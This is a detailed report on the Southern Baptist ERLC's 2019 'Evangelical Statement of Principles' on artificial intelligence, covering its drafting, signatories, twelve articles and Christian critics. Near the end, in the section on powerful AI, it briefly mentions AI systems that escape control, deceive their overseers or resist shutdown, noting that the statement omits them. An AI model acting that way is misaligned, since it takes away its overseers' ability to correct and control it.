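# The Southern Baptist ERLC and its 2019 evangelical statement on artificial intelligence

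## The commission, the drafting of the statement and the people who signed it

The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) is the public-policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), one of the largest Protestant bodies in the United States. On 11 April 2019 it published "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles", a preamble and twelve articles on how Christians should think about artificial intelligence (AI). Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible and personal conversion. The ERLC lists 68 evangelicals as signatories, most of them pastors or academics. The articles cover topics from medicine and work to sex and war, and share the premise that only human beings bear the image of God, so no machine can have their worth or take over their moral responsibility.

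### The SBC and the ERLC

Baptists from churches and missionary societies founded the SBC in Augusta, Georgia, in 1845. Christianity Today (2022) counted 48,000 churches in it, and the reference publisher EBSCO put its membership at just over 14 million, based on 2020 data. The SBC's annual meeting is also called the Southern Baptist Convention. Each cooperating church may send two voting representatives, called messengers, and churches that give more money may send up to twelve. Organisers expected more than 11,000 at the 2026 meeting in Orlando (Smietana, 2026, *SBC tries to move on from abuse crisis*).

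A statement from a Southern Baptist national office does not bind congregations, each of which settles its own doctrine, staff and budget. In its constitution, the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) says it "does not claim and will never attempt to exercise any authority" over a church. According to the SBC's guidance on church relations, its only sanction is to declare that a church is no longer in "friendly cooperation" and end the relationship. The constitution's tests for cooperation concern the SBC's confession of faith, financial contributions, sexual abuse and ethnic discrimination, but not AI. A congregation could therefore ignore the 2019 statement and keep its standing, so long as it held to the confession.

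The ERLC is one of several agencies that these churches fund together. It began in 1947 as the Christian Life Commission and took its present name in 1997, according to The Baptist Paper's *About the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission* (2025). Messengers elect the trustees who govern it. Under its ministry statement, the ERLC helps churches apply biblical ethics and represents the SBC's ethical positions to the public and to officials. The second job is awkward because the SBC has no hierarchy to determine what those positions are.

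The ERLC's *Advocacy Assessment Questions* (2024) describes how staff decide whether and how to speak on an issue. They first ask whether the Bible gives a basis for speaking, whether the confession takes a clear position, and whether messengers have voted on the subject. They then consider tactical matters such as coalition partners. AI is the document's example of a topic that no Bible verse addresses but to which biblical principles apply, chiefly human dignity. For the 2019 statement, the ERLC argued from Scripture and collected signatures, but it had no vote on AI to cite because messengers did not adopt a resolution on the subject until 2023.

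Some Southern Baptists doubt that the ERLC reflects their views and have brought motions to the annual meeting to reduce or end its funding. The dispute was continuing in July 2026, when Baptist Press' *Better Together* (2026) described how calls to abolish the agency had pained its new president, Evan Lenow.

### The image of God, and articles that affirm and deny

In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image, and Christians have long treated this as the basis of human worth. They disagree about what the image is. Some say it is reason or another capacity, while others, including the ERLC, say it is a role or status that God confers. *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 handbook on AI for churches, bases dignity on what God says about people, "not our performance, perceived usefulness, or mere capacities". Jason Thacker, who led the 2019 project, reasoned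 the same way in an essay for the ERLC on why the statement was necessary. He contrasted the doctrine with a materialist view of people as advanced organic computers, which he argued reduces a person's value to economic usefulness.

The choice matters a good deal for AI because machines that reasoned better than humans would threaten human worth if it came from reason, but not if God conferred it as a status. The argument has little to offer readers who do not believe in such a God. Materialists also need not accept Thacker's account of them, since many secular philosophers ground equal worth in the capacity to suffer or to choose, neither of which depends on economic output.

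Every article in the ERLC's *Evangelical Statement of Principles* consists of a paragraph that begins "We affirm", a paragraph that begins "We deny", and a list of Bible passages. The denial rules out readings that the affirmation alone would allow. Article 3, for instance, affirms the use of AI to aid moral decisions but denies that people may hand their accountability over to it.

American evangelicals knew the format well. The Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy of 1978, which defended the Bible's freedom from error, used it in nineteen articles, and the Nashville Statement of 2017, on marriage and sexuality, used it in fourteen. The Council on Biblical Manhood and Womanhood produced the Nashville Statement, and its president, Denny Burk, and executive director, Colin Smothers, both signed the AI statement. Other signers, among them Jim Daly of the ministry Focus on the Family and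 the pastor J.D. Greear, had earlier signed a declaration on marriage published in Christianity Today (2015). The format came out of disputes over doctrine, where the aim is to define who belongs. Its fit with AI is less obvious, since evangelicals in 2019 had hardly formed rival camps on machine learning.

### Nine months of drafting

Thacker told NC Family, a North Carolina group with a radio programme, that the ERLC decided to write its statement partly because of events at Google and other technology companies. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that processed drone video to help identify possible targets. Google gave up the contract and published AI principles, and other technology companies issued ethics statements too. In his essay, Thacker wrote that Google's conduct showed a lack of "moral clarity" and that neither companies nor governments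 are the ultimate authority on human dignity.

Joe Carter wrote in Evangel Magazine (2022) that the work took nine months, which would put its start in the summer of 2018, soon after the Maven affair. The ERLC's Research Institute ran the project under the agency's president, Russell Moore. Thacker, then the ERLC's creative director and an associate research fellow, did most of the drafting. He had help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019). Thacker also lists experts in foreign policy, ethics and business. Neither account names them.

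One identified outside reader was Tripp Parker, an Amazon manager and a founding expert of AI and Faith, a group that brings religious perspectives to AI ethics. The group and Thacker made contact around a conference at Seattle Pacific University in early December 2018. Thacker could not attend, but they kept emailing, and Parker reviewed a late draft. He therefore probably reviewed it in the last four months of the work, when he could comment on the text but had little chance to reshape it.

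### Why Moore wanted a statement

Moore told reporters that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. In WORLD's launch-day interview, *Artificial intelligence and human dignity*, he argued that Christians tend to overlook the moral questions a technology raises both before and after it spreads. Beforehand, moral warnings sound like science fiction, and once everyone has the technology, people no longer think of it in moral terms. He wanted churches to be ready before AI became that common. More than a decade earlier, as a professor of Christian ethics, he had already asked students to consider whether a church could baptise robots or cyborgs, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019).

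He also worried that driverless vehicles might eliminate transport jobs almost overnight, and that churches would have to care for the people who lost them. He told The Christian Post, in *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, that Christians in the tech industry felt alone in judging which projects their consciences allowed. If Christians kept out of the subject, he said, people with some other worldview would take their place. He did not oppose AI, however. Twelve days after the launch, Moore (2019), in *AI is OK (Sort of)*, wrote about faster Bible translation and a blind man who could reach Scripture through a home assistant, and he dismissed the idea of simply yelling at AI to stop.

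Transhumanism, the movement to improve on human nature through technology, came up in both interviews. Moore described it to WORLD as an attempt to gain something like godhood or eternal life, for example by downloading consciousness. He replied that humanity bears God's image, so no machine will make it obsolete, and that sin and death are faults only Christ can repair. He told the Christian Post that the movement's basic premise, that machines can replicate consciousness, is flawed. He said that transhumanism did not worry him, but that augmented reality and sex robots did.

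The published interviews contain no argument against that premise. Moore's target is also narrow, because a transhumanist who wants a longer life or a sharper memory does not need conscious machines. Only the reply about sin and death applies to that person.

Richard Land, Moore's predecessor at the ERLC, also signed the statement but sounded far less calm. In a release from Southern Evangelical Seminary, where he was president, he endorsed the text and said AI had already breached the line between human and machine. He asked how far AI could enhance a person's intelligence without making that person more or less than human. Article 12 of the statement denies that AI will make anyone more or less human.

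### The launch in Washington

The ERLC unveiled the statement on Thursday 11 April 2019 before an audience of dozens. Thacker moderated a panel at the event, according to *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019). Megan Reiss, a national security expert from Senator Mitt Romney's office, and Mark Tooley, president of the Institute on Religion and Democracy, joined Moore on the panel.

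Tooley published his remarks two days later in Juicy Ecumenism's *Christianity, Artificial Intelligence & National Security* (2019). He chided conservative Christians for their habitual pessimism and looked forward to driverless cars for the old and the blind. He thought AI may spare lives in war by setting weapons against weapons, but that fewer deaths may then tempt governments to fight more often. He also wanted the United States to keep its technological edge over China, which he saw as a surveillance police state. Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute, who favours letting people innovate without prior permission, welcomed the statement's effort to calm fears. The panel was a friendly platform for the statement and included no AI researcher.

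The statement came out at a lucky time. In February President Trump had issued an executive order that tied American leadership in AI to economic and national security. In the first week of April Google scrapped an AI ethics panel a week after announcing it, following an outcry over its members. On 8 April the European Commission published ethical guidelines for "trustworthy" AI. The statement had taken nine months to draft, so it can hardly have been a response to any of these events, though Christianity Today presented it as the next in the series. Thacker did cite Google's trouble with its ethics board as further proof that the company lacked a guiding ethic.

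### The signatories

The ERLC's edition of the statement prints each signatory's post beside the name. Sorted by the first post given, the 68 fall out like this:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and seminaries | 29 | Wayne Grudem (Phoenix Seminary), Richard Mouw (Fuller Theological Seminary), Karen Swallow Prior (Liberty University) |
| Pastors and other church leaders | 16 | Matt Chandler (The Village Church), J.D. Greear (The Summit Church; also SBC president), Fred Luter (Franklin Avenue Baptist Church) |
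| Christian organisations and SBC offices | 9 | Jim Daly (Focus on the Family), Gabriel Salguero (National Latino Evangelical Coalition), Ronnie Floyd (SBC Executive Committee) |
| Writers, speakers and media | 7 | Mark Galli (*Christianity Today*), Erick Erickson (*The Resurgent*), Jackie Hill Perry |
| ERLC staff and fellows | 6 | Russell Moore, Jason Thacker, Trillia Newbell |
| Technology industry | 1 | Tripp Parker (Amazon) |

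Twelve of the 29 academics worked at Southern Baptist seminaries. Five signers were current or former SBC presidents, which gave the statement influence within the convention, although none of them could commit a church to it. According to a note on the list, titles are for identification only, so Parker's name does not imply Amazon's endorsement.

At the launch, the ERLC described the signers as leaders and experts in economics, public policy, business, technology, ethics, biblical theology and medicine. This is clearly accurate for ethics and theology, but the list has few experts in the other fields. None of the signers' listed positions mentions economics. One signer, Scott James, has a medical degree but is listed as a church elder. Besides Parker, only John Dyer of Dallas Theological Seminary and Albert Erisman of the Institute for Business, Technology, and Ethics held positions with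 technology in the title.

Published counts of the signatories differ. The ERLC's launch explainer gave "over 60", and Christianity Today wrote that about 65 people had "initially" endorsed the text. Prude's *Evangelical leaders speak out on AI* reported more than 65, and Strode reported nearly 70 at the end of April. These figures all approximate a list of 68. In the online forum thread *The "Evangelical" Statement on AI*, a reader sorted the names into groups that add up to 69, which could reflect one late signature or a counting error. The ERLC's 2025 guide gives "over 70", which doesn't fit the list. More people may have signed later, as the word "initially" allows, but the guide reprints the articles without the names, and the ERLC may have rounded up.

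### Whether it was the first

Supporters have called the statement a first in three different ways. In 2019 AI and Faith wrote that it was, to the group's knowledge, the first statement of AI "best practices" by a Christian denomination. In the ERLC's *Nine months later*, Thacker called it the first set of such principles from a Protestant group. By 2025 the ERLC's guide described it as the first "faith-based" statement on AI ethics and the SBC's 2023 resolution as the first denominational one.

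AI and Faith's wording is wrong under the SBC's own rules, because an agency issued the 2019 text and individuals signed it, but messengers did not adopt it as the convention's position. Thacker wrote that the drafters were "not claiming to speak for all evangelicals". The 2025 guide is right on this point to treat the two documents separately.

Thacker's claim is more modest and has some support. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor and founder of the organisation CoCreatorsTech, told the Christian Post that few denominations tried to address these issues. In 2018 his own denomination, the Presbyterian Church (USA), had voted down a proposal to study AI and automation. However, this evidence covers only denominations, and a "Protestant group" could also be a seminary, charity or study centre.

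The 2025 wording makes the broadest claim with the least evidence. It covers Catholics, Jews, Muslims and everyone else, but the guide does not survey what they had published. The best-known Catholic counterpart, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, came later, in February 2020, though that does not rule out earlier statements. Christianity Today made the safest claim on launch day, describing the statement as the most prominent consideration of AI among American evangelicals.

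## What the twelve articles say

The first three articles set out what people and machines are. The next eight apply that view to particular fields, from medicine to war, and the last is about the future.

### Worth, tools and responsibility

In the ERLC's text, the opening argument has four steps:

1. God made every human being in his image, with equal worth, dignity and moral agency (Article 1).
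2. Nothing else in creation shares that status, and people should not assign it to technology (Article 1).
3. AI is a product of human creativity and therefore a kind of technology (Article 2).
4. AI therefore cannot be a moral agent, meaning a being that is responsible for what it does, and humans keep all the responsibility (Article 3).

The ERLC treats human worth as a status rather than an ability, so the drafters could concede in Article 3 that AI "often mimics or exceeds human ability" without weakening their case. Smeltzer (2022), in the Baylor University thesis *A Christian Ethic for AI?*, traces this reasoning to the order of creation in Genesis, which places God at the top, humans beneath him and everything else under human rule.

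The move from worth to moral agency is the weakest part. Worth may well be a status that God confers, but people usually think of moral agency as an ability to understand reasons and control one's conduct. On the ERLC's view a newborn baby has full human worth, yet nobody blames a newborn for anything. If a baby can have worth without agency, the two are separate, and a machine's lack of worth does not prove that it lacks agency. Article 3 also treats agency as an ability when it calls technology "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency", but it gives no evidence of what machines cannot do. The signers extend the claim to any AI "that will ever be created", which only a theological premise could support.

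A secular reader could still accept much of the statement. Many already believe that people have equal worth whatever their talents, that today's AI is a human product, and that those who build or use a tool must answer for the results. Smeltzer concluded that a diverse community could share the Christian limits on AI, and quoted an Australian government framework under which machines should serve humans. But a secular reader cannot adopt the ERLC's reason for these views, which is that God made humans in his image and will judge only them. This difference would matter if a machine ever seemed to understand moral reasons. A secular reader would want to examine the machine, whereas a signer would already have ruled out that it could be an agent.

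The ERLC's own launch explainer confusingly calls self-driving cars "artificial moral agents", a status that Article 3 says they cannot have. *The FAQs*, published the following week by the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, uses the same phrase but adds four grades of agent from the philosopher James Moor. The lowest grade covers any machine that affects people for good or ill. The second covers machines with constraints against unethical outcomes, and the third covers machines with algorithms for acting ethically. Only agents in the highest grade have free will, consciousness and intentions, as humans do. A self-driving car belongs in one of the middle grades, so the explainer is compatible with Article 3 if the article denies machines only the highest grade. *The FAQs* leaves open whether a machine could ever reach that grade.

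Article 3 also denies that humans "can or should" cede their responsibilities to AI. The word "should" looks redundant if people cannot give their accountability away. The article probably means that people may hand over tasks but remain accountable for the outcome, and should not pretend otherwise. The software engineer Jonathan Bartlett read it this way in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019), part of a dispute over self-driving cars. In his view, programmers who let a system learn its choices from large amounts of data have made their decisions ahead of time and still answer for them. Moore seems to have meant something stricter when he warned the launch audience about "the temptation to outsource moral decisions to algorithms", in Strode's report. His warning suggests that people should make some decisions themselves, not merely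 accept the blame for them, and the article's wording fits both views.

Article 2 denies that "the use of AI is morally neutral". This does not contradict what Thacker wrote in Christianity Today in November 2018, that AI is "neither good nor bad", because the denial concerns how AI is used. He told NC Family that Christians should view AI like any other tool, such as a shovel or the printing press. The preamble adds that people can design tools in ways that dishonour God, so designers share the blame with users. Later ERLC documents go further and deny that technology itself is neutral.

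The same article warns that AI is "not worthy of man's hope, worship, or love". At the launch, Thacker compared the danger to the golden calf, the idol in Exodus, according to Religion News Service. The warning also covers people who don't literally worship technology but expect it to meet humanity's deepest needs.

### From medicine to public policy

Seven of the applied articles concern civilian life and domestic government. Most of their firm rules are in the denials.

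| Article | What the signers accept | What they reject |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Medicine | AI in diagnosis and treatment, within the usual principles of medical ethics | Utilitarian allocation of care that overrides the dignity of life; medical AI as a way to improve or "complete" people |
| 5. Bias | AI that finds and removes bias in human decisions | Uses that violate human dignity or bring people's autonomy under state power |
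| 6. Sexuality | Sex only within marriage between a man and a woman; no use of AI | AI for sexual pleasure |
| 7. Work | AI that aids work or helps people use their gifts | Reducing worth to economic contribution; "lives of pure leisure" |
| 8. Data and privacy | Data collection with consent and ethical guidelines | Manipulation and coercion; generative AI that distorts truth |
| 9. Security | AI in policing, intelligence and surveillance | Uses that dehumanise or harm people or suppress free expression |
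| 11. Public policy | A role for the public in shaping AI policy | Violations of God-given rights; governing authority for AI |

Article 4 adopts four standard principles of secular medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) because they agree with love of neighbour. It also rejects a worldview in which medical AI is a means of "improving, changing, or completing human beings". This wording is a problem because much ordinary medicine changes people. Thacker told NC Family about his father, who had lost a leg, and spoke hopefully of thought-controlled artificial limbs as a way back to a normal life, so the drafters probably meant to allow repair and reject enhancement. But the article does not distinguish the two, and the same memory implant might restore one patient and enhance another. The article also does not explain how a hospital should choose between patients when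 it has too few beds.

Article 5 states that bias is inherent in AI because humans make it, and that people must keep checking for it. Smeltzer gives the example of sensors in self-driving cars, which researchers found detected lighter skin more readily than darker skin because of the pictures used to train them. A harder case is a lender that uses AI to predict who will repay a loan when the true repayment rates differ between groups. The lender can make a given score mean the same risk for everyone, or make the error rates equal across groups, but generally cannot do both. The article's demand that AI treat all people as having equal worth does not determine which it should choose.

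Article 6 contains the clearest prohibition. The Gospel Coalition described sex robots that could move, express emotions and hold simple conversations, and argued that they could teach men to treat women as objects. Secular readers could share that objection without accepting the article's doctrine of marriage. Neither the objection nor the doctrine clearly covers a chatbot that offers romance without sex, or AI that helps a doctor treat a married patient's sexual dysfunction.

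Article 7 rejects "lives of pure leisure", but it counts as work the many ways in which people serve each other, paid or unpaid. Someone who lived on a state income from automated industry but cared for an elderly parent would still be working. The article therefore leaves room for a basic income, though not for idleness as a goal. Its reason is theological, because in Genesis God labours, rests and gives people work. The article gives churches a duty to care for those who lose their jobs, and to encourage employers and governments to invest in people. It does not settle whether an employer may replace staff with AI, or who should pay for their retraining.

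Article 8 makes consent to the use of personal data necessary but not sufficient. Smeltzer recounts how the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, shared patient records with Google DeepMind in 2015 and 2016 without the patients' consent, to help create an app for managing acute kidney injury. This would be wrong under Article 8 however useful the app was. The article also covers cases where people do consent. If a gambler accepts an app's terms and the company then uses his data to send him betting offers when he is least able to resist, it has exploited him even though he agreed. People later disputed whether consent should be compulsory even in medical research. The ban on generative AI that distorts truth was far-sighted for April 2019. It clearly covers a fake video of a politician, but it is unclear how it applies to a retouched portrait.

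Articles 8 and 9 are hard to reconcile. Under Article 8, governments should not violate privacy "even in the pursuit of the common good", yet Article 9 accepts surveillance, which intrudes on privacy for that purpose. The two are consistent only if some surveillance does not violate privacy, and the statement has no test, such as a court warrant, for deciding which surveillance that is. When San Francisco banned the use of AI in city surveillance in May 2019, Thacker told NC Family that the city was leaning towards privacy over security, but he did not say whether it was right. He did condemn China's use of facial recognition to track and detain Uyghur Muslims, an abuse of basic rights that Article 9 clearly forbids.

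Article 9 also rejects security uses that "harm our fellow human beings". Smeltzer reports that the data scientist Elias Kruger objected that AI in policing is guaranteed to harm someone. The signers presumably meant unjust harm, since they cite Romans 13, in which rulers punish wrongdoers on God's behalf. They would have avoided the objection by adding the word "unjust".

Article 11's ban on giving AI "governing authority" would rule out a machine as legislator or judge. The ban is harder to apply to a welfare office where software assesses each claim and an official signs whatever result it produces. The official keeps the legal authority, but in practice the software determines who gets paid. The article is also unclear about who should make AI policy. It gives the public a role and warns against leaving decisions to developers or governments, but it names no other body through which the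 public could act.

### A machine that selects a target

Article 10 applies love of neighbour and just war principles, the traditional Christian tests for when and how war may be fought, to the use of AI in war. One of these tests, discrimination, allows soldiers to target combatants but not civilians. The signers accept that AI may reduce deaths and require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables. They did not apply these principles to a particular weapon, so the following case is this report's analysis, not ERLC teaching.

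Suppose an army sends a drone over a valley to find missile launchers. The drone's software compares camera images with stored pictures of launchers, picks out a truck and fires on it. An officer could approve each target beforehand, or watch and stop any strike that looked wrong. Or nobody might look until a panel studied the recordings afterwards. This last arrangement is plausible; *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) discusses weapons that may kill without a final human judgment.

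Prior approval clearly satisfies Article 10, as does live supervision if the officer has time to intervene. Review after the strike is harder to judge. Because the article requires oversight *or* review, a panel that examined every strike would seem to meet its wording. The article's next sentence supports this reading because it requires "continual review" of data and decision-making processes, where "review" means an audit rather than permission to fire.

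The denial in Article 10 supports the opposite conclusion, because the signers reject the idea that people can delegate "human agency" in war to AI. If no person chose the truck, the machine seems to have chosen it. A commander could reply, along Bartlett's lines, that he made the choice in advance when he set the type of target, the area and the time limit. That is a good answer for an hour's flight over empty desert, but a poor one for a week's patrol among villages, where he cannot foresee whom the drone will meet. A review after the strike may lead to punishment for one mistake and prevent the next, but it comes too late for the people in the truck. Relying on such a review therefore complies with the wording of Article 10 but defeats much of its purpose.

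The loose wording may have been deliberate. In his Christianity Today essay, written while the ERLC was drafting the statement, Thacker predicted that the speed of combat would leave people a shrinking role in choosing targets. He thought the American policy of keeping a human involved might not last if other countries used more autonomous weapons. He still wanted the United States to develop AI weapons to defend the oppressed. Requiring a person to approve every strike would have committed the signers to a practice that Thacker, the lead drafter, doubted could last.

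Other Christian writers have started from similar premises and gone further than the ERLC. The Gospel Coalition published a just war argument for banning weapons that find and attack targets on their own, as distinct from guided missiles whose target a human has already chosen. *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington think tank, also argues from the image of God that humans must answer for killing. The Pentagon's directive, as The Washington Stand quotes it, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A panel review held after a strike would be less likely to meet that standard than the ERLC's, although "appropriate" leaves commanders wide discretion.

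Now suppose the truck was carrying villagers. Under Article 10, "human agents bear full moral responsibility" for what the system did, but the article does not identify which agents. The commander ordered the mission, officials approved the weapon, engineers trained the software and a company sold it. Each may have acted reasonably on the information available. Philosophers call a wrong for which no individual seems fully to blame a responsibility gap. The signers rule out such a gap but do not explain how to assign responsibility in a case like this.

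One answer consistent with the articles is that whoever chooses to use a system with unpredictable errors accepts the blame for them. International humanitarian law is similar in practice, since it holds states and other military actors responsible for what they do with any weapon. Article 3 instead concerns the judgment of God, who, unlike a court-martial, would need no rule for dividing the blame.

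### Powerful AI and the refusal to fear it

In Article 12 the signers predict that AI will "far surpass many human abilities" and develop in ways people cannot yet imagine. They say they do not fear this, because God is all-knowing and nothing humans create can defeat his plan of redemption. Strode reported that Thacker told the launch audience the statement was "not a fearful document".

Christians kept their trust in providence, God's government of history, through plagues and world wars. That trust makes them confident about the final outcome, but it gives them no reason to expect that the arrival of powerful AI will go well. The signers did not treat it as a reason for carelessness either, since they acknowledge in the preamble "potential risks posed by AI if used without wisdom and care".

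The risks the articles describe come almost entirely from misuse and misplaced trust. Governments could use AI to suppress speech, companies to exploit data and armies to commit war crimes. People could put their hope in AI, hand their moral decisions over to it or let it govern them. Bias is a partial exception because it can arise against a designer's wishes, and the articles' remedy for it is more human oversight. The articles do not discuss an AI system that escapes human control, for example by pursuing goals its makers never intended, deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown.

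A few phrases come close to addressing an AI system that takes control on its own. Under Article 1, technology should never "be used to usurp or subvert" human dominion, but that wording implies a human user. Article 11's ban on delegating governing authority likewise assumes that people hand the authority over. Article 12 denies that anything humans create will supplant them as God's image bearers, but this is a claim about status, which would remain intact even if a system seized control of a country's power grid.

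Timing explains part of the omission. The ERLC noted in its launch explainer that general AI, able to do many or all of the intellectual tasks a human can, did not exist, and Thacker told NC Family that nobody knew whether it was possible. Reviewing the statement's first nine months for the ERLC, he said that the drafters had kept the text concise and that advanced general AI was among the issues "not pressing yet". But he also listed sexuality among those issues, and it received its own article. He also said the statement addresses advanced AI. It does address the worth of such AI, but not how people would keep control of it.

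No article requires developers to test an AI system before release, keep the power to shut it down or, if they can do neither, leave it unbuilt. Article 3 does hold humans responsible for the actions of the tools they create, and Thacker's Christianity Today essay cited the just war principle against weapons that people cannot control or contain. Together these imply that developers should not build an AI system they cannot control, but the signers did not draw that conclusion.

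## Criticisms, replies and a comparison with Catholic documents

The first reactions were mostly friendly. David Brenner, an attorney and founding member of AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the ERLC had made "a pioneering move". He thought the statement's religious grounding made its ethics more consistent than the case-by-case judgments of Facebook and Google. Slate covered the statement favourably, according to AI and Faith. Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* praised the signers for making their theology explicit in a debate where people rarely examine their assumptions about what minds and machines are. In the secular press, The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* mocked evangelical leaders for announcing God's views on AI and accused them of chasing headlines and money.

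The more useful criticism came from other Christians. Brenner himself found the text "less strong on the practical issues posed by cutting edge technology". Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, gave the most detailed criticism. His team uses machine learning to find out why drugs become toxic and which kidneys surgeons can safely transplant. He called the document disappointing in The Wall Street Journal (2019) a month after its launch.

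### Who signed, and what they knew about AI

Swamidass compared the statement with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, a declaration on world evangelism. Its drafters worked in an open process, and 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted it. He wrote that the ERLC statement's signers were mostly "relatively conservative American Protestants", and he thought this explained why a document on AI affirmed just war and traditional marriage. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University told Christianity Today that he wished the statement were "more diverse and inclusive, theologically as well as technologically", though he considered it a constructive first step.

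Jason Thacker, the lead drafter, answered such complaints in the ERLC's review of the statement's first nine months. He wrote that the narrow theology was "by design" because the drafters did not claim to speak for all evangelicals. This is a fair defence, since an agency of one denomination could hardly convene evangelicals from around the world. However, the ERLC called its text an evangelical statement, not a Southern Baptist one, and recruited signers from outside the convention. No signer on the launch list gave a position outside the United States. The theology also excluded some evangelicals, such as Mennonite pacifists, who could not affirm an article that accepts just war.

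Evangelicals have since joined broader efforts. In TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026), an evangelical describes helping to reach agreement on five principles in Rome, including accuracy and privacy, and then meeting other faith leaders in Athens to develop them.

Swamidass's second complaint was that almost none of the signers had expertise in AI. He wrote that the text often reads as if nobody had consulted AI scientists and ethicists. Christopher Benek, the Presbyterian pastor who otherwise commended the ERLC, also thought the statement lacked input from technologists. The drafters did consult some technologists, though one of them, Tripp Parker of Amazon, saw only a late draft.

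*Umjetna inteligencija* (2023), a Croatian translation of the statement, lists 73 signers, up from the original 68. The additions include one clear specialist, Michael Covington, a retired researcher from the University of Georgia's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. One specialist in 73 is still consistent with Swamidass's "almost none". Smeltzer also counted 73 signers in 2022, so the "over 70" in the ERLC's 2025 guide was probably right.

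Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer who answered Swamidass in Mind Matters, thought the signers needed little technical knowledge. He argued that the statement contains almost nothing about AI technology and applies traditional Christian teaching about humans and their tools to a new kind of machine. A member of a Southern Baptist church criticized the statement for nearly the same reason in *Evangelicals Take on Artificial Intelligence*, an online discussion of Swamidass's article, after replacing "AI" with "metallurgy" and "the internal combustion engine" and finding that several sentences still worked.

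The substitution works well for Article 2, on AI as technology, but not for Article 3, because nobody is tempted to hand moral responsibility to an engine. Bartlett is right that a theologian can discuss that temptation without knowing how to train a neural network. But the signers also set rules for particular fields, where a lack of practical knowledge could do harm.

### Consent to medical research

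Article 8 treats informed consent to the use of personal data as "requisite". Swamidass objected that researchers can ethically do without it in many important studies, and that a rule with no exceptions "has the effect of shackling life-saving scientific work". Bartlett did not reply on this point.

Suppose researchers want to learn which donated kidneys are likely to fail, and need the records of 50,000 past transplant patients. Many have died or moved away, so asking each one for consent is impractical, and leaving out those the researchers cannot reach might distort the results. American research rules allow an ethics board to waive consent in such a case if, among other conditions, the risk to patients is minimal and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

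A signer could defend the waiver by citing Article 4, which accepts doing good as a principle of medical ethics. Article 8 makes that difficult, because it forbids violating privacy "even in the pursuit of the common good", and the common good is the main reason for granting a waiver. The signer might reply that studying records with the names removed violates nobody's privacy. That is sensible, but it relies on an argument that is not in the article. Swamidass is therefore right about the text, and the drafters could have met his objection by adding the word "normally".

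He exaggerates the likely damage, though, because the ERLC has no power over hospitals or ethics boards. The "religious barrier" he feared would affect only evangelicals who took the article as a rule for their own research or medical records.

### The car that must choose whom to endanger

Swamidass also asked whether a self-driving Tesla should risk its passengers' lives by swerving to avoid a pedestrian. The signers hold only humans responsible for moral decisions, and he thought they seemed to oppose leaving this one to a machine. If so, he argued, they risked "unnecessary prohibitions of life-saving technology". Bartlett replied that Swamidass had misread Article 3, which concerns who deserves the blame and does not forbid people to automate a choice they have made in advance.

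A self-driving car with one passenger might be travelling at 40 miles an hour when a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. It could brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian, or swerve into a wall and endanger the passenger. No human could make that decision in the less than a second available. People at the manufacturer would have settled the car's behaviour months earlier, by writing a rule or by choosing the data and tests that shaped its software.

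Bartlett's reading fits the denial in Article 3. The article does not ban self-driving cars, because the manufacturer remains accountable whichever way the car goes. But Swamidass's confusion is understandable, because the affirmation in the same article approves of AI that will "inform and aid" human moral decisions, and a self-driving car does not advise anyone. A reader who concluded that a person must decide at the moment of danger would have to reject self-driving cars even if they killed fewer people than human drivers do.

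Bartlett also left open the original question of whether the car should swerve. Knowing that the manufacturer is responsible does not help its engineers decide. Article 1 affirms the equal worth of all people, which would stop them from favouring the passenger merely because he paid for the car, but it does not settle what they should do when one life is at risk on each side. They might reasonably have the car brake and stay in its lane, since other road users can predict that, but this judgment about traffic does not come from any of the articles.

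It is as unclear here as in the drone case who deserves the blame, whether at the company or outside it. Bartlett conceded that current AI often leaves the chain of responsibility ambiguous, especially for consumers. The Southern Baptist reader thought he was exaggerating the problem, because law and insurance would adapt to cases where the owner was asleep in the back seat when the car crashed. They probably would, but deciding who pays would still leave open who is to blame.

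Swamidass also objected to the sentence in Article 12 that "God alone has the power to create life". He accepted it as a traditional way to honour God's authority, but feared that here it implied artificial minds were either impossible or immoral, and he would have preferred a list of questions to a set of convictions. The sentence does not quite imply this, since a computer could conceivably have a mind without being alive. Other articles do treat the matter as settled, however, by denying that any AI could ever be a moral agent or equal a human in worth. Smeltzer quotes Richard Mouw, who signed the statement, praising it for "raising the right questions" and defending it as a call to discernment that was never meant to cover each topic fully.

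### Job losses and small churches

Benek told The Christian Post that the ERLC had been short-sighted about automation. He said the McKinsey Global Institute had forecast 11–22% unemployment in the United States by 2030. He added that 57% of American churches have fewer than 100 members and that many struggle to pay a pastor. He argued that even an 11% fall in giving could halve the number of churches within a decade.

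Benek's unemployment range is doubtful, since it was not McKinsey's central forecast. In its best-known report on automation, *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), McKinsey estimated that up to a third of American workers might have to change occupation by 2030, but expected enough new work for full employment in most of its scenarios. Benek's range may describe a worst case, or workers who would lose a job and then find another.

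His next step is weaker still. American unemployment was just under 4% in 2019, so a rise to 11% would put about seven more workers in every hundred out of a job. If those workers had given as much as everyone else and then stopped completely, giving would fall by roughly 7 or 8%, not 11%. If only churches with fewer than 100 members closed, almost nine in ten of them would have to close to halve the national number of churches. A church that lost a tenth of its income could share a pastor with a neighbouring church or employ one part-time instead of closing.

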